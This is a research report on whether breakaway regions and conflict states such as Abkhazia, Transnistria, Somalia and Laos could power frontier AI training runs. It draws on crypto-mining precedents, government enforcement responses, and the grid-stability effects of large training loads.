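Breakaway regions seldom control their own electricity. Abkhazia gets most of its power from a dam it shares with Georgia and much of the rest from Russia. Transnistria, on Moldova's eastern edge, has a power station larger than any in Laos, but the station depends on gas that foreign companies deliver and foreign intermediaries pay for. In conflict states, the limit is more often domestic, because equipment is damaged, fuel is scarce or power lines do not reach customers.

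### Abkhazia

Abkhazia consumes 4 to 4.5 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, according to OC Media's *Will Abkhazia be able to avoid an energy collapse this winter?* That is an average of 170 to 190 MW for at most 240,000 people. GPT-6 Astra's training run averaged an estimated 195 to 230 MW, more than the whole territory uses.

The daily figure may be too low for a full year. *Occupied Abkhazia Faces Electricity Crisis* (Avdaliani, 2025) gives 1.8 billion kWh a year from the shared dam and an annual shortage of 700 to 750 million kWh. If the 1.8 billion kWh is Abkhazia's share of the dam's output, the territory needs about 2.5 billion kWh a year, or nearly 290 MW on average. Dzhansukh Nanba, the first deputy prime minister, said in November 2024 that the grid was losing 25 to 27 percent of its electricity and that this was practically the size of the deficit. If those losses equal the shortage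 Avdaliani gives, total supply would average 300 to 340 MW, which is also above the daily figure. Consumption fell only slightly in 2025, so the daily figure probably describes a mild season.

The Enguri dam feeds the largest hydropower plant in the South Caucasus. The reservoir is in Georgian-controlled territory and the generators are in Abkhazia, so neither government can run the plant alone. Under an unwritten agreement, Georgia takes 60 percent of the electricity and Abkhazia takes 40 percent, for which it has not paid. In recent winters Abkhazia has taken as much as 100 percent and still run short.

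The shortage comes in winter because the reservoir is usually very low by December, though the level varies greatly from year to year. In early November 2026 the water stood at 509 meters, nearly 44 meters higher than a year before, according to Pronedra's *Абхазия договорилась с Россией о закупке электроэнергии на зиму* (2026). OC Media reports that the November 2025 level was 56 meters above that of November 2024, which puts the reservoir at around 409 meters at the start of the winter of 2024–25, when the authorities rationed power. The energy minister, Batal Mushba, attributed the 2025 improvement to extra spending on Russian electricity, which lets operators leave water behind the dam.

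Relying on one plant is a risk at any time of year. On July 24, 2026, a fault at Enguri blacked out Abkhazia after most of Georgia had lost power, as Sputnik's *媒体：阿布哈兹断电* (2026) reported. Engineers restored the supply the same night, according to RIA Novosti's *Электроснабжение Абхазии полностью восстановлено* (2026). Maintenance can shut the plant for far longer. In 2021 Enguri was closed from January 20 until early May while workers repaired the tunnel that feeds it. A 90-day training run starting on January 20 would have had no power from Enguri.

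Russia covers Abkhazia's winter power shortage, on terms that depend on politics. *Winter is coming. Is Abkhazia's energy sector prepared?* reports that Russia gave Abkhazia electricity worth 10 billion rubles between 2020 and 2024. In September 2024, after Abkhazia failed to pass a law letting Russians buy homes there, Moscow began charging market rates. Avdaliani reports that daytime imports cost about 30 million rubles a day. Abkhazia could afford only nighttime power, at 8 to 10 million rubles a night.

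Russia resumed free electricity deliveries to Abkhazia on December 23, 2024, promising 327 million kWh. That would average about 150 MW over 90 days, so the connection between them can probably carry a load of that size. Abkhazia has a contract to buy Russian power if needed in the winter of 2026–27, but it had not used the contract by early November because the reservoir was so full.

If Russia wanted a training cluster in Abkhazia, it could probably supply the electricity. But Russia would then be choosing to host the cluster, which it could do more easily on its own territory. A treaty that bound Russia would give it a reason to withhold the electricity, even if no one could inspect Abkhazia.

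The local grid is in poor condition. Nanba said more than 80 percent of the infrastructure was close to failure. Replacing worn-out equipment and lines would cost 12 billion rubles, about $150 million, according to a May 2025 audit. Three smaller hydropower plants of 40 MW each are idle because the government cannot pay to restore them. Russian specialists inspected the cascade of plants in the Gali district in the summer of 2025, but nobody has published the results.

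The utility, Chernomorenergo, had installed about 26,000 meters by September 2026 and was collecting around 70 percent of what customers owed, according to Apsnypress's *Энергохозяйство Абхазии готовится к зимнему сезону* (2026). A year earlier it was collecting 54 percent. Many rural lines are still in bad condition, and repairs to them will continue into 2027.

The state news agency's *«Черноморэнерго» наводит порядок в сетях Абхазии* (2026) reports that the new meters and grid work cut load by 30 to 40 percent. A cut of that size across the whole territory would free 50 to 75 MW, based on OC Media's consumption figure. But the utility has an interest in reporting success, and a drop measured before winter is weak evidence about load in January.

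Electricity is very cheap for those who can get it. Companies paid 3.2 rubles per kWh in late 2025, or about 4 US cents. At that price, the electricity for a 90-day run at 100 MW would cost about $9 million, compared with $15 million at Laos's export price.

### Transnistria

The Cuciurgan power station, also known as MGRES or MoldGRES, has a design capacity of about 2,520 MW. At that output it could run Colossus 2 with plenty to spare, but it has not had nearly enough fuel to do so.

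Until the end of 2024, Russia's Gazprom supplied Transnistria with about 5.7 million cubic meters of gas a day, and the region did not pay for it. Moldova's energy ministry gives that figure in Moldpres' *Ministerul Energiei explică de ce electricitatea de la MGRES nu mai este* and says the Cuciurgan power plant needs about 3 MWh of gas to make 1 MWh of electricity. A cubic meter of gas contains roughly 10.5 kWh, so the whole supply could have generated at most about 830 MW on average. Actual output was lower because homes and factories burned some of the gas.

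The gas stopped on January 1, 2025, and Cuciurgan switched to coal. Its output that month is disputed. Constantin Borosan, a senior official at Moldova's energy ministry, put the maximum combined output of Cuciurgan and the Dubăsari hydropower plant at 154 MW, against a peak load of 219 MW. The region closed the 30 percent gap by cutting power to street lighting, water systems and industrial zones, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Power system in Transnistria may completely fail*. But Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said Cuciurgan alone was producing 200 to 220 MW, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy* (2025).

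Coal consumption supports the lower number. The station burned about 1,000 tons a day, according to IPN's *Tiraspol needs 100,000 tons of coal after depleting previous reserves*. It uses anthracite, a hard coal that holds about 7 MWh of heat per ton. If the station is as efficient with coal as with gas, 1,000 tons a day would generate about 100 MW on average. Zelenskyy may have confused the station's output with the region's demand.

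Coal is a poor long-term substitute. On January 3, 2025, the Government of Moldova (2025) estimated that stocks would last 30 to 50 days. These stocks came from a reserve dating from 2013, which would take more than 100,000 tons to refill. The boilers were designed for high-quality anthracite from the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Moldova's energy ministry names South Africa, Vietnam and the United States as alternative sources, but says coal from all three would be expensive and difficult to transport. Converting the boilers to another type of coal would take 9 to 12 months and cost about €9.5 million per boiler, plus €20 to €30 million for repairs to the station.

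Gas deliveries resumed in February 2025, in smaller quantities. The Hungarian company MET brings the gas to Moldova's border, and intermediaries in Dubai pay for it, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* (2026). The intermediaries have changed several times. Officials in Tiraspol, the region's capital, have described the money sometimes as Russian credit and sometimes as humanitarian aid.

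By August 2026 the region was receiving 2.5 to 3 million cubic meters of gas a day. If the Cuciurgan power station burned all of it, the station would average 365 to 440 MW, but the region also needs gas for heating and industry. A steady 100 MW cluster would need nearly 700,000 cubic meters a day, about a quarter of the total.

Even this reduced supply is unreliable. PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune, la aproape doi ani* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the station stopped generating from gas and started a coal unit on November 13, 2026. Gas deliveries fell by about a third that week. The station returned to gas around November 20, and a Transnistrian deputy prime minister, Sergei Obolonik, called the energy situation tense but controlled. Vesti's *Молдавская ГРЭС в Приднестровье перешла с угля на газ* (2026) reported that he blamed two years of uncertainty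 on European Union sanctions. On November 27 the station switched to coal again, and the authorities gave no reason.

*Moldova ar putea reveni la procurarea energiei de la MoldGRES* (Tofilat and Muravschi, 2025) identifies a possible route for Russia to restore the old gas volumes. TurkStream, the pipeline that carries Russian gas to the EU, is full, but a second connection between Turkey and Bulgaria can carry about 11 million cubic meters a day and has been carrying 4 to 9 million. The unused 2 to 7 million could generate roughly 290 to 1,020 MW at Cuciurgan if the rest of the route had room and the station's old units still worked. Transnistria could therefore in principle supply a frontier training run, but only if Russia provided the gas and several other countries let it through.

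A commercial developer would find cheaper electricity elsewhere. Moldova's energy ministry estimates that electricity generated at Cuciurgan from market-priced gas would cost €220 per MWh, compared with the average of €134 that Moldova's state buyer paid in July 2026. At €220, the electricity for a 90-day training run at 100 MW would cost nearly €48 million.

The station has also lost its main customer. Izvestia's *Выходят в свет* (2026) reports that it has sold nothing to the rest of Moldova since January 1, 2025, and that in November 2026 Moldova opened a €61 million power line that bypasses Transnistria. bne IntelliNews' *Moldova’s separatist Transnistria faces second year of economic collapse* reports that the regional economy shrank by almost 18 percent in 2025. With idle units at a large station and a need for money, the government might be receptive to an unusual buyer, but the buyer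 would still have to bring fuel.

### Somaliland, Northern Cyprus and the Kurdistan Region

Somaliland governs itself, but most states regard it as part of Somalia. The *Optimized Cost Electricity Generation and Transmission Development Plan for Somalia* (2025), from the federal Ministry of Energy and Water Resources, covers a "Northwestern" network that appears to correspond to Somaliland. It forecasts peak demand there of 207 MW in 2030, about 35 percent of the forecast for the whole country. If Somaliland has the same share of Somalia's present generating capacity, it has about 125 MW, but this is a guess because its shares of demand and capacity may differ.

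The figures for Northern Cyprus and the Kurdistan Region are unsourced round numbers from before 2026 and show only the order of magnitude. Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognizes, has around 400 MW of capacity and peak demand above 300 MW. The capacity is mostly oil-fired, and the fuel arrives by sea.

The Kurdistan Region of Iraq is autonomous but does not claim to be a separate state. Its grid is much larger than the others, with more than 7,000 MW installed and around 4,000 MW delivered, which is more than Myanmar's national grid delivers at its best hours. Most of the power comes from gas, and much of the gas comes from a single field, Khor Mor. A rocket attack on the field in November 2025 cut power output by around 3,000 MW. The grid could supply a training cluster on an ordinary day, but one successful strike on the field could interrupt training.

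### Small grids that run on diesel

Somalia had 361.5 MW of generating capacity in 2025, according to ITSF (2025), a foundation that sets standards for energy certificates. Fuel-burning plants accounted for 303 MW and solar for 51 MW. The total is misleading because the country has no national grid. Private companies run separate networks, each with its own generators and lines, sometimes side by side in the same city. Most of the generators are small diesel engines. Losses on these networks reportedly reach 50 percent.

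A cluster in Somalia could therefore draw only on the power that one or two companies in one city could spare. The ministry notes that large customers already buy from two providers or build their own small grids. A developer would probably have to build its own grid, in which case the country's existing capacity would hardly matter.

Estimates of Somali demand differ widely. ITSF gives about 400 million kWh for 2022, an average of 46 MW. The ministry forecasts 3.4 billion kWh in 2030, which would require growth of about 31 percent a year. Either the 2022 figure misses much of what private companies sell or the forecast is very optimistic. The ministry collected data directly from the companies and got higher figures than a previous study, which suggests that undercounting explains at least part of the gap.

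Supply hours are a better guide to what the networks deliver. In a 2025 survey, 71 percent of households reported having electricity, but only 21 percent got more than eight hours a day, according to the World Bank's *Somalia growth continues but shocks and aid cuts intensify risks* (2026).

South Sudan has even less. The government put total capacity at about 130 MW, and only around half of that both worked and served the public, according to the World Bank. A 2022 survey found that 5.4 percent of people had electricity. The grid barely exists outside Juba, the capital. OpenInfraMap (2026), a volunteer-maintained map of the world's infrastructure, shows 57 kilometers of power lines in the country.

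OpenInfraMap also lists only 83 MW of power stations, 53 MW of it solar, whereas the World Bank says all of South Sudan's electricity comes from burning fuel. The dates may explain part of this conflict. A 37 MW solar plant at Nesitu, near Juba, was finished in 2022 but was still unconnected in February 2026, when the energy minister promised that it would supply Juba within four months (Daniel, 2026). Even when connected, it would average only about 7 MW if it performed like the new solar farm in northern Laos.

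Juba's main plant has a capacity of 33 MW and has carried a load of up to 27 MW, according to an undated report in the Sudans Post. Customers were using that much power within one year, although planners had expected it to take two. A 10 MW cluster would draw more than a third of the plant's highest reported load, and a 30 MW cluster would exceed it.

The Central African Republic and Haiti are in the same range, and their figures are also unsourced round numbers from before 2026. The Central African Republic has less than 100 MW, most of it for the capital, Bangui. Haiti has around 300 MW installed, but less than half of it works. Its state utility has long struggled to pay for fuel, and armed gangs control many of the roads that fuel and repair crews would use.

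### Larger grids that lack fuel, lines or secure imports

Some conflict states built much bigger power systems before their wars. The numbers for the six countries below are again unsourced round figures from before 2026. They are accurate enough to compare the grids by size but too rough to calculate headroom.

Syria had about 8,500 MW of capacity before its civil war began in 2011. In early 2025 it was generating around 1,500 MW, and many households got two to four hours of power a day. Gas was the most urgent shortage, because several working stations had no fuel. New imports raised output later that year. A grid in this condition can recover quickly when fuel arrives, as Myanmar's partly did.

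Yemen's public grid had about 1,500 MW before 2015 and has since split between rival authorities. Its largest gas-fired station, at Marib, is cut off from many of its former customers. The southern port of Aden runs largely on imported fuel and has lost power when deliveries stopped. Many households have turned to solar panels, which would do little to power a training cluster through the night.

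Sudan had between 3,500 and 4,000 MW of installed capacity, including the 1,250 MW Merowe dam on the Nile. The dam needs no fuel, but drones struck its substation in January 2025 and caused widespread blackouts. It is unclear how much power Sudan's stations can now deliver. If Merowe is intact, the most plausible site for a cluster is next to the dam, just as the most plausible sites in Myanmar are next to its isolated hydropower stations, though the transformers would remain an easy target.

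Libya has the largest grid of the group, with more than 10,000 MW installed and 7,000 to 8,000 MW available, which is about equal to its summer peak demand. It produces its own oil and gas. A site drawing a gigawatt would take about an eighth of the available capacity, and the grid may have capacity to spare in cooler months. Libya's weakness is political, since rival governments and militias have repeatedly shut oil fields and attacked power lines to extract concessions.

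Afghanistan imports about four fifths of its grid electricity, roughly 700 MW, from Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Iran. Its position resembles Abkhazia's, except that it has four suppliers instead of one patron. Any of them could reduce supply over an unpaid bill, and the long lines to Kabul cross mountains where snow and sabotage have brought down towers.

The Democratic Republic of Congo's two Inga dams on the Congo River have a combined design capacity of about 1,775 MW, out of roughly 3,000 MW nationally, and the river flows steadily all year. But the dams are in the far west, and the mines that need the power are about 1,700 kilometers away, connected by a single direct-current line. About four in five people in the country have no electricity. A training cluster at Inga would avoid the long line, but it would compete with Kinshasa and the mines for whatever power the aging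 turbines produce.

The table puts the figures together. "Rough" marks the unsourced estimates.

| Territory | Installed (MW) | Delivered or available (MW) | Demand or supply | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | Shares Enguri with Georgia | Varies with water and Russian supply | 170–190 MW average; perhaps 290 MW | 2024–25; OC Media, Avdaliani |
| Transnistria | 2,520 (Cuciurgan, rough) | 154 at most, on coal | 219 MW peak | January 2025; Ukrainian News Agency |
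| Somaliland | 125 (guess) | Unknown | 207 MW peak forecast for 2030 | 2025; Somalia's Ministry of Energy and Water Resources |
| Northern Cyprus | 400 | Unknown | Over 300 MW peak | Rough |
| Kurdistan Region | Over 7,000 | 4,000 | Demand exceeds supply | Rough |
| Somalia | 361.5 | Unknown | 21% of households get over 8 hours a day | 2025; ITSF, World Bank |
| South Sudan | 130 | About 65 | 5.4% of people have electricity | 2022 survey; World Bank |
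| Central African Republic | Under 100 | Unknown | Mostly Bangui | Rough |
| Haiti | 300 | Under 150 | Frequent long cuts | Rough |
| Yemen | 1,500 before 2015 | A few hundred | Long daily cuts | Rough |
| Syria | 8,500 before 2011 | 1,500 in early 2025 | 2–4 hours a day in early 2025 | Rough |
| Sudan | 3,500–4,000 | Unknown | Wide blackouts | Rough |
| Libya | Over 10,000 | 7,000–8,000 | Peak about equal to supply | Rough |
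| Afghanistan | A few hundred | 700 imported, plus domestic output | Demand exceeds supply | Rough |
| DR Congo | 3,000 | Well below installed | About 20% of people have electricity | Rough |

### The fuel shock of 2026

A rise in world oil prices in 2026 directly affected diesel-powered grids. The World Bank warns that in Somalia, where nearly all generation uses diesel, higher fuel prices quickly raise the cost of electricity, transport and food. It expects Somali inflation to rise from 3.7 percent in 2025 to 6 percent in 2026. South Sudan is also exposed because, according to the Sudans Post, its businesses and government offices rely heavily on private generators.

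The same shock would matter much less to a well-funded developer. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kWh, so a 10 MW cluster would need about 60,000 liters a day, or two road tankers. Over 90 days that is 5.4 million liters, which would cost about $11 million even at $2 a liter. By comparison, the 6,700 H100s that 10 MW could power would have cost around $210 million at 2025 prices. High prices force households and shops to use less long before they would stop a training run. The run would stop if the tankers failed to arrive, and in a country at war, whoever holds the port or the road can block them.

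## What happened when cryptocurrency miners connected to weak grids?

Some weak grids have already carried large computing loads because cheap electricity attracts cryptocurrency miners. Bitcoin mining machines make huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the miner who finds an answer first receives new coins. The machines run day and night, and electricity is their main running cost.

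At their peak, miners in Laos used 500 MW, well above the minimum of 260 to 305 MW estimated for GPT-6 Astra's training run. Miners in Abkhazia, operating mostly without permission, drew 40 to 45 MW, about twice as much as the cluster that trained GPT-4.

### Abkhazia's miners

Miners in Abkhazia were using power from the Enguri dam by 2015 or 2016, according to *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Some paid as little as half a US cent per kWh, at which a 3.5-kilowatt mining machine running all month uses about $13 of electricity. JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* describes a resident of the capital who put one on his balcony in 2024. He paid about $1,500 for it and expected to earn that back in six months, or about $250 a month.

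In an early crackdown, Abkhazia's utility, Chernomorenergo, disconnected 15 mining sites with a combined capacity of just under 9 MW to get through a winter, CoinGeek reported. The government later legalized mining briefly, then banned it. JAMnews' *Energy crisis in Abkhazia* quotes a man who bought his machine legally in 2021 and kept running it after the ban.

In February 2023, security forces in Abkhazia seized more than 1,000 mining machines in three weeks, including 171 in a car repair shop close to the utility's offices. Each machine probably drew about 3.3 kW, judging by a later seizure of 49 machines that together used 162 kW. At that rate, the February seizures freed little more than 3 MW, less than 1 percent of the 460 MW that Abkhazia used on average that January.

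The estimate of 40 to 45 MW comes from the utility, Chernomorenergo. Alper, in *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down ‘All Large Crypto Mining Farms’*, quotes the energy minister, Dzhansukh Nanba, who said that the utility had carried out a "stress test" earlier in 2024 and that no large farms were still operating. The head of the utility, Timur Jinjolia, gave the same range at a government meeting on December 9, 2024, according to Interfax's *Abkhazia to temporarily shut down Internet in Abkhazia to counter cryptocurrency mining* (2024). In these reports, neither man explains how the test worked. At 3.3 kilowatts each, 12,000 to 14,000 machines would draw that much power.

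By then, daytime electricity in the territory lasted 4 hours and 40 minutes, and the government was buying night-time power from Russia two or three days at a time until its money ran out, JAMnews reported. Schools and kindergartens closed for a week from December 10. The government also asked internet providers to shut down between midnight and 7 a.m. to stop the miners, who need a connection to receive puzzles and send back answers.

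Free Russian electricity began to arrive on December 23, but the utility still had to bring back scheduled power cuts from January 2 until February 7, 2025. Russia later extended the free supply to April 15, according to Caucasian Knot's *A mining farm was discovered in Abkhazia*.

### How much of the shortage did miners cause?

Jinjolia said miners used about 350 million kWh a year, slightly more than half of the shortage. A constant load of 40 MW would use that much in a year, so he seems to have calculated the figure from the lower end of the test result.

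Other accounts give miners a much smaller share because they measure it against total consumption rather than the shortage. JAMnews' *Large crypto-mining farm discovered in Abkhazia; owner said to be "influential person"* reports that Abkhazia's annual use grew from 2 to 3 billion kWh after 2019. Miners using 350 million kWh would account for 12 percent of the 3 billion. Both shares can be right, because the shortage was only about a quarter of consumption.

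JAMnews has also published a claim that illegal mining raised consumption by 50 percent. Total consumption has grown by that much since 2019, and the utility's estimate of miners' consumption equals only about a third of the increase. Mining may have been heavier in earlier years, since RUSI reports a steep fall after 2023. But even if miners had caused all the growth, their demand would have averaged only about 115 MW.

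"Half the deficit" probably overstates the miners' effect too. The shortage comes in winter, but Jinjolia's figure covers the whole year. In the six months from November to April, a 40 MW load uses 175 million kWh, about a quarter of a 700 million kWh shortage. The miners' summer consumption adds to the winter shortage only if operators could otherwise have saved that water behind the dam. The blackouts must also have stopped many of the machines.

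Jinjolia had a reason to stress mining, because the other explanations reflected badly on his company. Nanba had said that grid losses were about as large as the deficit. Some of those losses were probably electricity that miners stole, so mining and grid losses overlap as explanations.

Miners therefore caused roughly a quarter to a half of the shortage. Low water and Russia's decision to start charging for imports better explain why that winter was so much worse than others. Police were still finding mining farms in the autumn of 2026, when the reservoir was nearly full and Abkhazia had not needed to buy Russian power. Energy experts told JAMnews that the region would lack a stable winter supply even without miners.

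Miners can also overload particular lines. During another winter of blackouts, the utility said illegal mining had pushed the line from Russia past its permitted load, according to Cryptonews' *Crypto Miners Blamed for Abkhazia Power Outages*.

### Why the bans did not work

A temporary ban on importing and using mining machines runs until the end of 2026. By early 2025, a law to ban mining outright had passed only its first reading, and miners with their own supply from small hydropower plants could still operate freely. When a parliamentary committee tried to discuss the bill, one member shot another dead. Eyewitnesses said the argument was over whether to exempt those plants.

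Criminal penalties applied only to farms that drew more than about 300 kilowatts, or some 90 machines. The interior minister complained that whenever police found a farm that large, several people would claim to own parts of it, and each would get only an administrative penalty. Confiscated machines filled the warehouse because officials could not destroy them without a court order.

Many residents believed that the authorities knew who owned the big mining farms and protected them. When police found a large one in the village of Akarmara, social media users claimed that it had 500 machines and belonged to someone close to the president. The interior ministry published its account a week late and named two ordinary residents as the owners.

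The raids continue. In September 2026 police seized 45 machines from a private property in the village of Pakuash, according to Apsnypress's *45 майнинг-аппаратов изъяли в в селе Пакуашь* (2026). In late November they took three from a flat in Tkuarchal, Caucasian Knot reported.

These failures matter for small training runs. The 171 machines in the repair shop drew about 560 kilowatts. A training run on H100s drawing 490 kilowatts could reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, in 90 days. The farm of 49 machines had its own industrial transformer, which the owner had connected to the grid illegally. Abkhazia's authorities find sites of this size, but sometimes only after the sites have been running for months or years.

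### Laos invites the miners in

In September 2021, the month China banned all cryptocurrency activity, the Lao prime minister's office authorized six companies to mine and trade cryptocurrency under power purchase agreements, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The miners could use rainy-season power that the state utility, EDL, was paying for but could not sell.

The rules favored large users. Each miner had to take at least 10 MW under a renewable six-year contract and deposit $5 million with the central bank, Blockworks reports. The government offered discounted electricity in the rainy season and let companies import machines tax-free. Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025) reports a license price of roughly $500,000 and a tax of $1 million for every 10 MW. Fifteen companies eventually got licenses.

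Crypto miners' power consumption in Laos peaked at 500 MW in 2021 and 2022, deputy energy minister Chanthaboun Soukaloun told Reuters (*Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026*, The Star). The country's grid, where total demand peaked at about 1,800 MW in August 2022, had therefore taken on up to 500 MW of computing within 16 months.

Consumption may have stayed near that level for longer than Soukaloun suggested. In May 2024 an EDL adviser said mining made up over a third of domestic demand, according to Varadhan's *Crypto boom, erratic rain spark outages in Laos*. *Securing Affordable Energy for the Growing Industrial, Commercial, and Residential Sectors* (Kyophilavong, 2024) gives domestic consumption that year as 13,762 GWh, an average of 1,570 MW, a third of which is about 520 MW. But it also reproduces an EDL breakdown that lists crypto separately, and no category except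 industry exceeds 25 percent. By that breakdown, miners averaged at most 380 MW, unless EDL counted some of them as industry.

Growth in total demand points to an even lower average. The Laotian Times' *Laos: Electricity Consumption Surges 45 Percent in Three Years* reports that the energy ministry had forecast a 21 percent rise over three years, but demand rose 45 percent, which the ministry blamed largely on miners. The growth beyond the forecast comes to about 260 MW. The 500 MW figure is probably a peak, with average use between 260 and 500 MW.

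### Why Laos turned against mining

The load did little harm in the rainy season, since the domestic grid still had more than 1,000 MW to spare in August and September 2022. In the dry season, the miners competed with other users for electricity. Laos imported 828 million kWh more than it exported in the first four months of 2024, an average of 285 MW. Without the miners, that deficit would probably have been small or nonexistent. The imports cost twice as much as Laos earned from exports, according to the Pulitzer Center.

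Location also mattered. A mining farm in the north could use power that the grid cannot carry to Vientiane, but one near Vientiane or the southern city of Pakse was likely to increase imports from Thailand, as Keith Barney of the Australian National University told the Pulitzer Center.

The income was disappointing too. Bitcoin lost more than 60 percent of its value in 2022, and mining companies fell about $20 million behind on their payments. The government cut the debt by half. In 2023, less than two years into the miners' six-year contract, the government refused power to mining projects that had not yet started, and EDL gave priority to local customers and exports to Thailand during a drought.

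US authorities accuse one licensed company, Warp Data, of belonging to a network of shell companies controlled by the founder of Cambodia's Prince Group, who allegedly ran cryptocurrency scams that used forced labor. If the accusation is true, a criminal group obtained a large power supply in Laos by applying for a license.

By October 2025 the electricity supply to miners had fallen to about 150 MW. Soukaloun said that mining created few jobs and less value than other industries, and that the supply might end by the end of March 2026. The government had planned to stop supplying miners in 2025 but continued because heavy rain had increased hydropower output. Only two months before the interview, the technology ministry had reaffirmed plans to expand mining.

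No report seems to confirm that the cutoff happened. Power cuts were still frequent in September 2026, but The Straits Times attributes them to exports and an aging grid, without mentioning miners. Vientiane's overloaded transformers would have needed replacing even if the last 150 MW of mining had ended.

Soukaloun named AI data centers among the industries that should get the electricity instead of cryptocurrency miners. A training cluster would need at least as much power per site as the largest miners and bring few jobs once built. The government might still welcome one now but reconsider after a dry year.

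### Mining elsewhere

Transnistria passed a law in 2018 to encourage mining, and a state-backed technology park offered miners electricity at 4.3 cents per kWh. According to a report by the Moldovan organization Anticoruptie, cited by RUSI, the website of one firm, Goweb International, listed a mining capacity of "40 MWh". The firm presumably meant 40 MW, which would be about 18 percent of the region's peak load in January 2025. The figure is the company's advertised capacity, and no measurement of its consumption seems to be available. It is also unclear what happened to the machines when the free gas stopped.

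In Svaneti, a mountainous region of Georgia, the state provides free electricity to support tourism and help residents cope with the harsh conditions. *Meters to kill Mountain Crypto?* (Lomsadze, 2026) describes how residents used this electricity to mine cryptocurrency until they strained the local grid, and the government's response is to install meters.

The figures for three larger cases, Ethiopia, Iran and Kazakhstan, are unsourced round numbers from before 2026. Ethiopia supplied miners with about 600 MW, mostly from new dams, and then stopped issuing permits. Iran's government estimated in 2021 that licensed miners used 300 MW and unlicensed ones about 2,000 MW, and it banned all mining for several months. Miners in Kazakhstan used more than 1,000 MW in 2021, until the grid operator cut them off during a winter shortage.

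| Place | Largest reported load (MW) | Size relative to the grid | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abkhazia | 40–45 in 2024; perhaps more earlier | 12–13% of average use | Bans, raids, internet shutdowns |
| Laos | 500 | 28% of peak demand in 2022 | Invited miners, then reduced supply |
| Transnistria | 40 (company's claim) | 18% of peak load | Encouraged mining |
| Ethiopia (rough) | 600 | Over 10% of installed capacity | Stopped new permits |
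| Iran (rough) | 2,300 | About 3% of installed capacity | Temporary bans, raids |
| Kazakhstan (rough) | Over 1,000 | About 5% of installed capacity | Cut off supply |

These loads were spread over many sites. In Laos, 500 MW was divided among 15 companies, an average of 33 MW each. A mining building in the southern province of Attapeu reportedly holds 6,000 machines, which would draw about 20 MW. These cases are good evidence that a weak grid can deliver tens of megawatts to one computing site and hundreds in total, but not that it can deliver 300 MW to a single building, where one fault would disconnect the whole load.

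### How a training run differs from a mining farm

Every guess a mining machine makes is independent of the others. If the power fails, the machine loses a moment's work and starts again when the supply returns, while machines elsewhere carry on. But the chips in a training run have to exchange results continually, so if some of them lose power, the rest must wait and the run has to restart from its last saved copy.

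Idle time is also much more expensive in training. The balcony machine in Abkhazia cost about $430 per kilowatt of power, while H100s cost about $21,000 per kilowatt at 2025 prices, nearly 50 times as much. A better mining machine would narrow the gap, but a miner could still afford to wait through a six-hour blackout that, if repeated daily, would be ruinous for a training cluster. Because mining hardware is relatively cheap, miners could accept rainy-season discounts, and old machines remain worth running wherever electricity is nearly free.

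Miners can also move when electricity runs short. In November 2021, shortages in southern Kazakhstan led the mining company Xive to move its farm out of the area (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Moving a training cluster would take much longer because it depends on high-speed links between its chips and on heavy cooling equipment.

A developer also could not hide a large cluster the way Abkhazia's miners hid their machines. The miners could spread them across thousands of flats and barns, with each machine drawing about as much power as a heater or two. A 40 MW training cluster would have about 27,000 H100s, which would normally have to be in the same building or in buildings close together. Anyone with authority over the substation could cut power to the cluster in minutes. In this respect, enforcement against large training runs would be easier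 than Abkhazia's experience suggests.

Other government measures would work less well against AI training than against mining. Miners leave when electricity prices rise or Bitcoin's price falls, but higher electricity prices would hardly deter the developer of a training cluster. Shutting down the internet at night would not stop a training run whose data and chips are all in one place.

Converting mines to training would also require new hardware. Bitcoin machines use chips that can do almost nothing except mine, so Abkhazia's thousands of machines are useless for AI. A developer could avoid some of the slowest work by reusing the substations and power contracts at a large mining site.

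Governments also acted slowly compared with the length of a training run. Laos began to restrict new mining projects more than a year after licensing the first companies, and four years after inviting miners in, it was still supplying them with 150 MW. Abkhazia has tried for years to stop mining, but miners are still there. If the power stayed on, a 90-day run could finish long before a government responded like this.

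## What do a training cluster and an unreliable grid do to each other?

Mining machines work independently, so their combined demand is fairly steady while the power stays on. The chips in a training run work in step, and when they pause together, the site's demand can fall by nearly half in less than a second. A small grid may not adjust in time. Grid faults and power cuts can also stop the training run.

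### Frequency, inertia and automatic load shedding

Generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's *frequency*, which is normally 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in most countries and 60 Hz in the United States. If customers suddenly draw more power than the generators produce, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, and they slow down. If demand suddenly drops, they speed up. Over the next few seconds, governors on the generators adjust the flow of water, steam or fuel to restore the balance.

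Until the governors respond, only *inertia*, the tendency of heavy rotating machines to keep turning, slows the change. Engineers measure it as H, the number of seconds a generator could supply its full rated output from its rotational energy alone. H is about 2 to 6 seconds for most large generators. Solar panels and ordinary battery systems add no inertia.

A standard formula gives the speed at which frequency starts to change:

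initial rate of frequency change = f × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency in Hz, ΔP is the sudden gap between supply and demand in MW, and H is the average inertia in seconds. S is the combined rating of the generators running at that moment, in megavolt-amperes, which are close enough to megawatts for a rough calculation. S excludes idle power stations, so a grid's installed capacity is a poor guide to how well it can absorb a shock.

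Suppose demand changes suddenly by 50 MW on an isolated 50 Hz grid with 200 MW of generators running and an H of 3 seconds. The frequency starts to change at 50 × 50 / (2 × 3 × 200), or about 2 Hz per second. With 3,500 MW running, it starts to change at about 0.1 Hz per second. The table gives the rate in Hz per second for other cases with the same H.

| Sudden change | 200 MW running | 1,000 MW running | 3,500 MW running |
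|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 50 MW | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 MW | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 300 MW | Larger than the grid | 2.5 | 0.7 |

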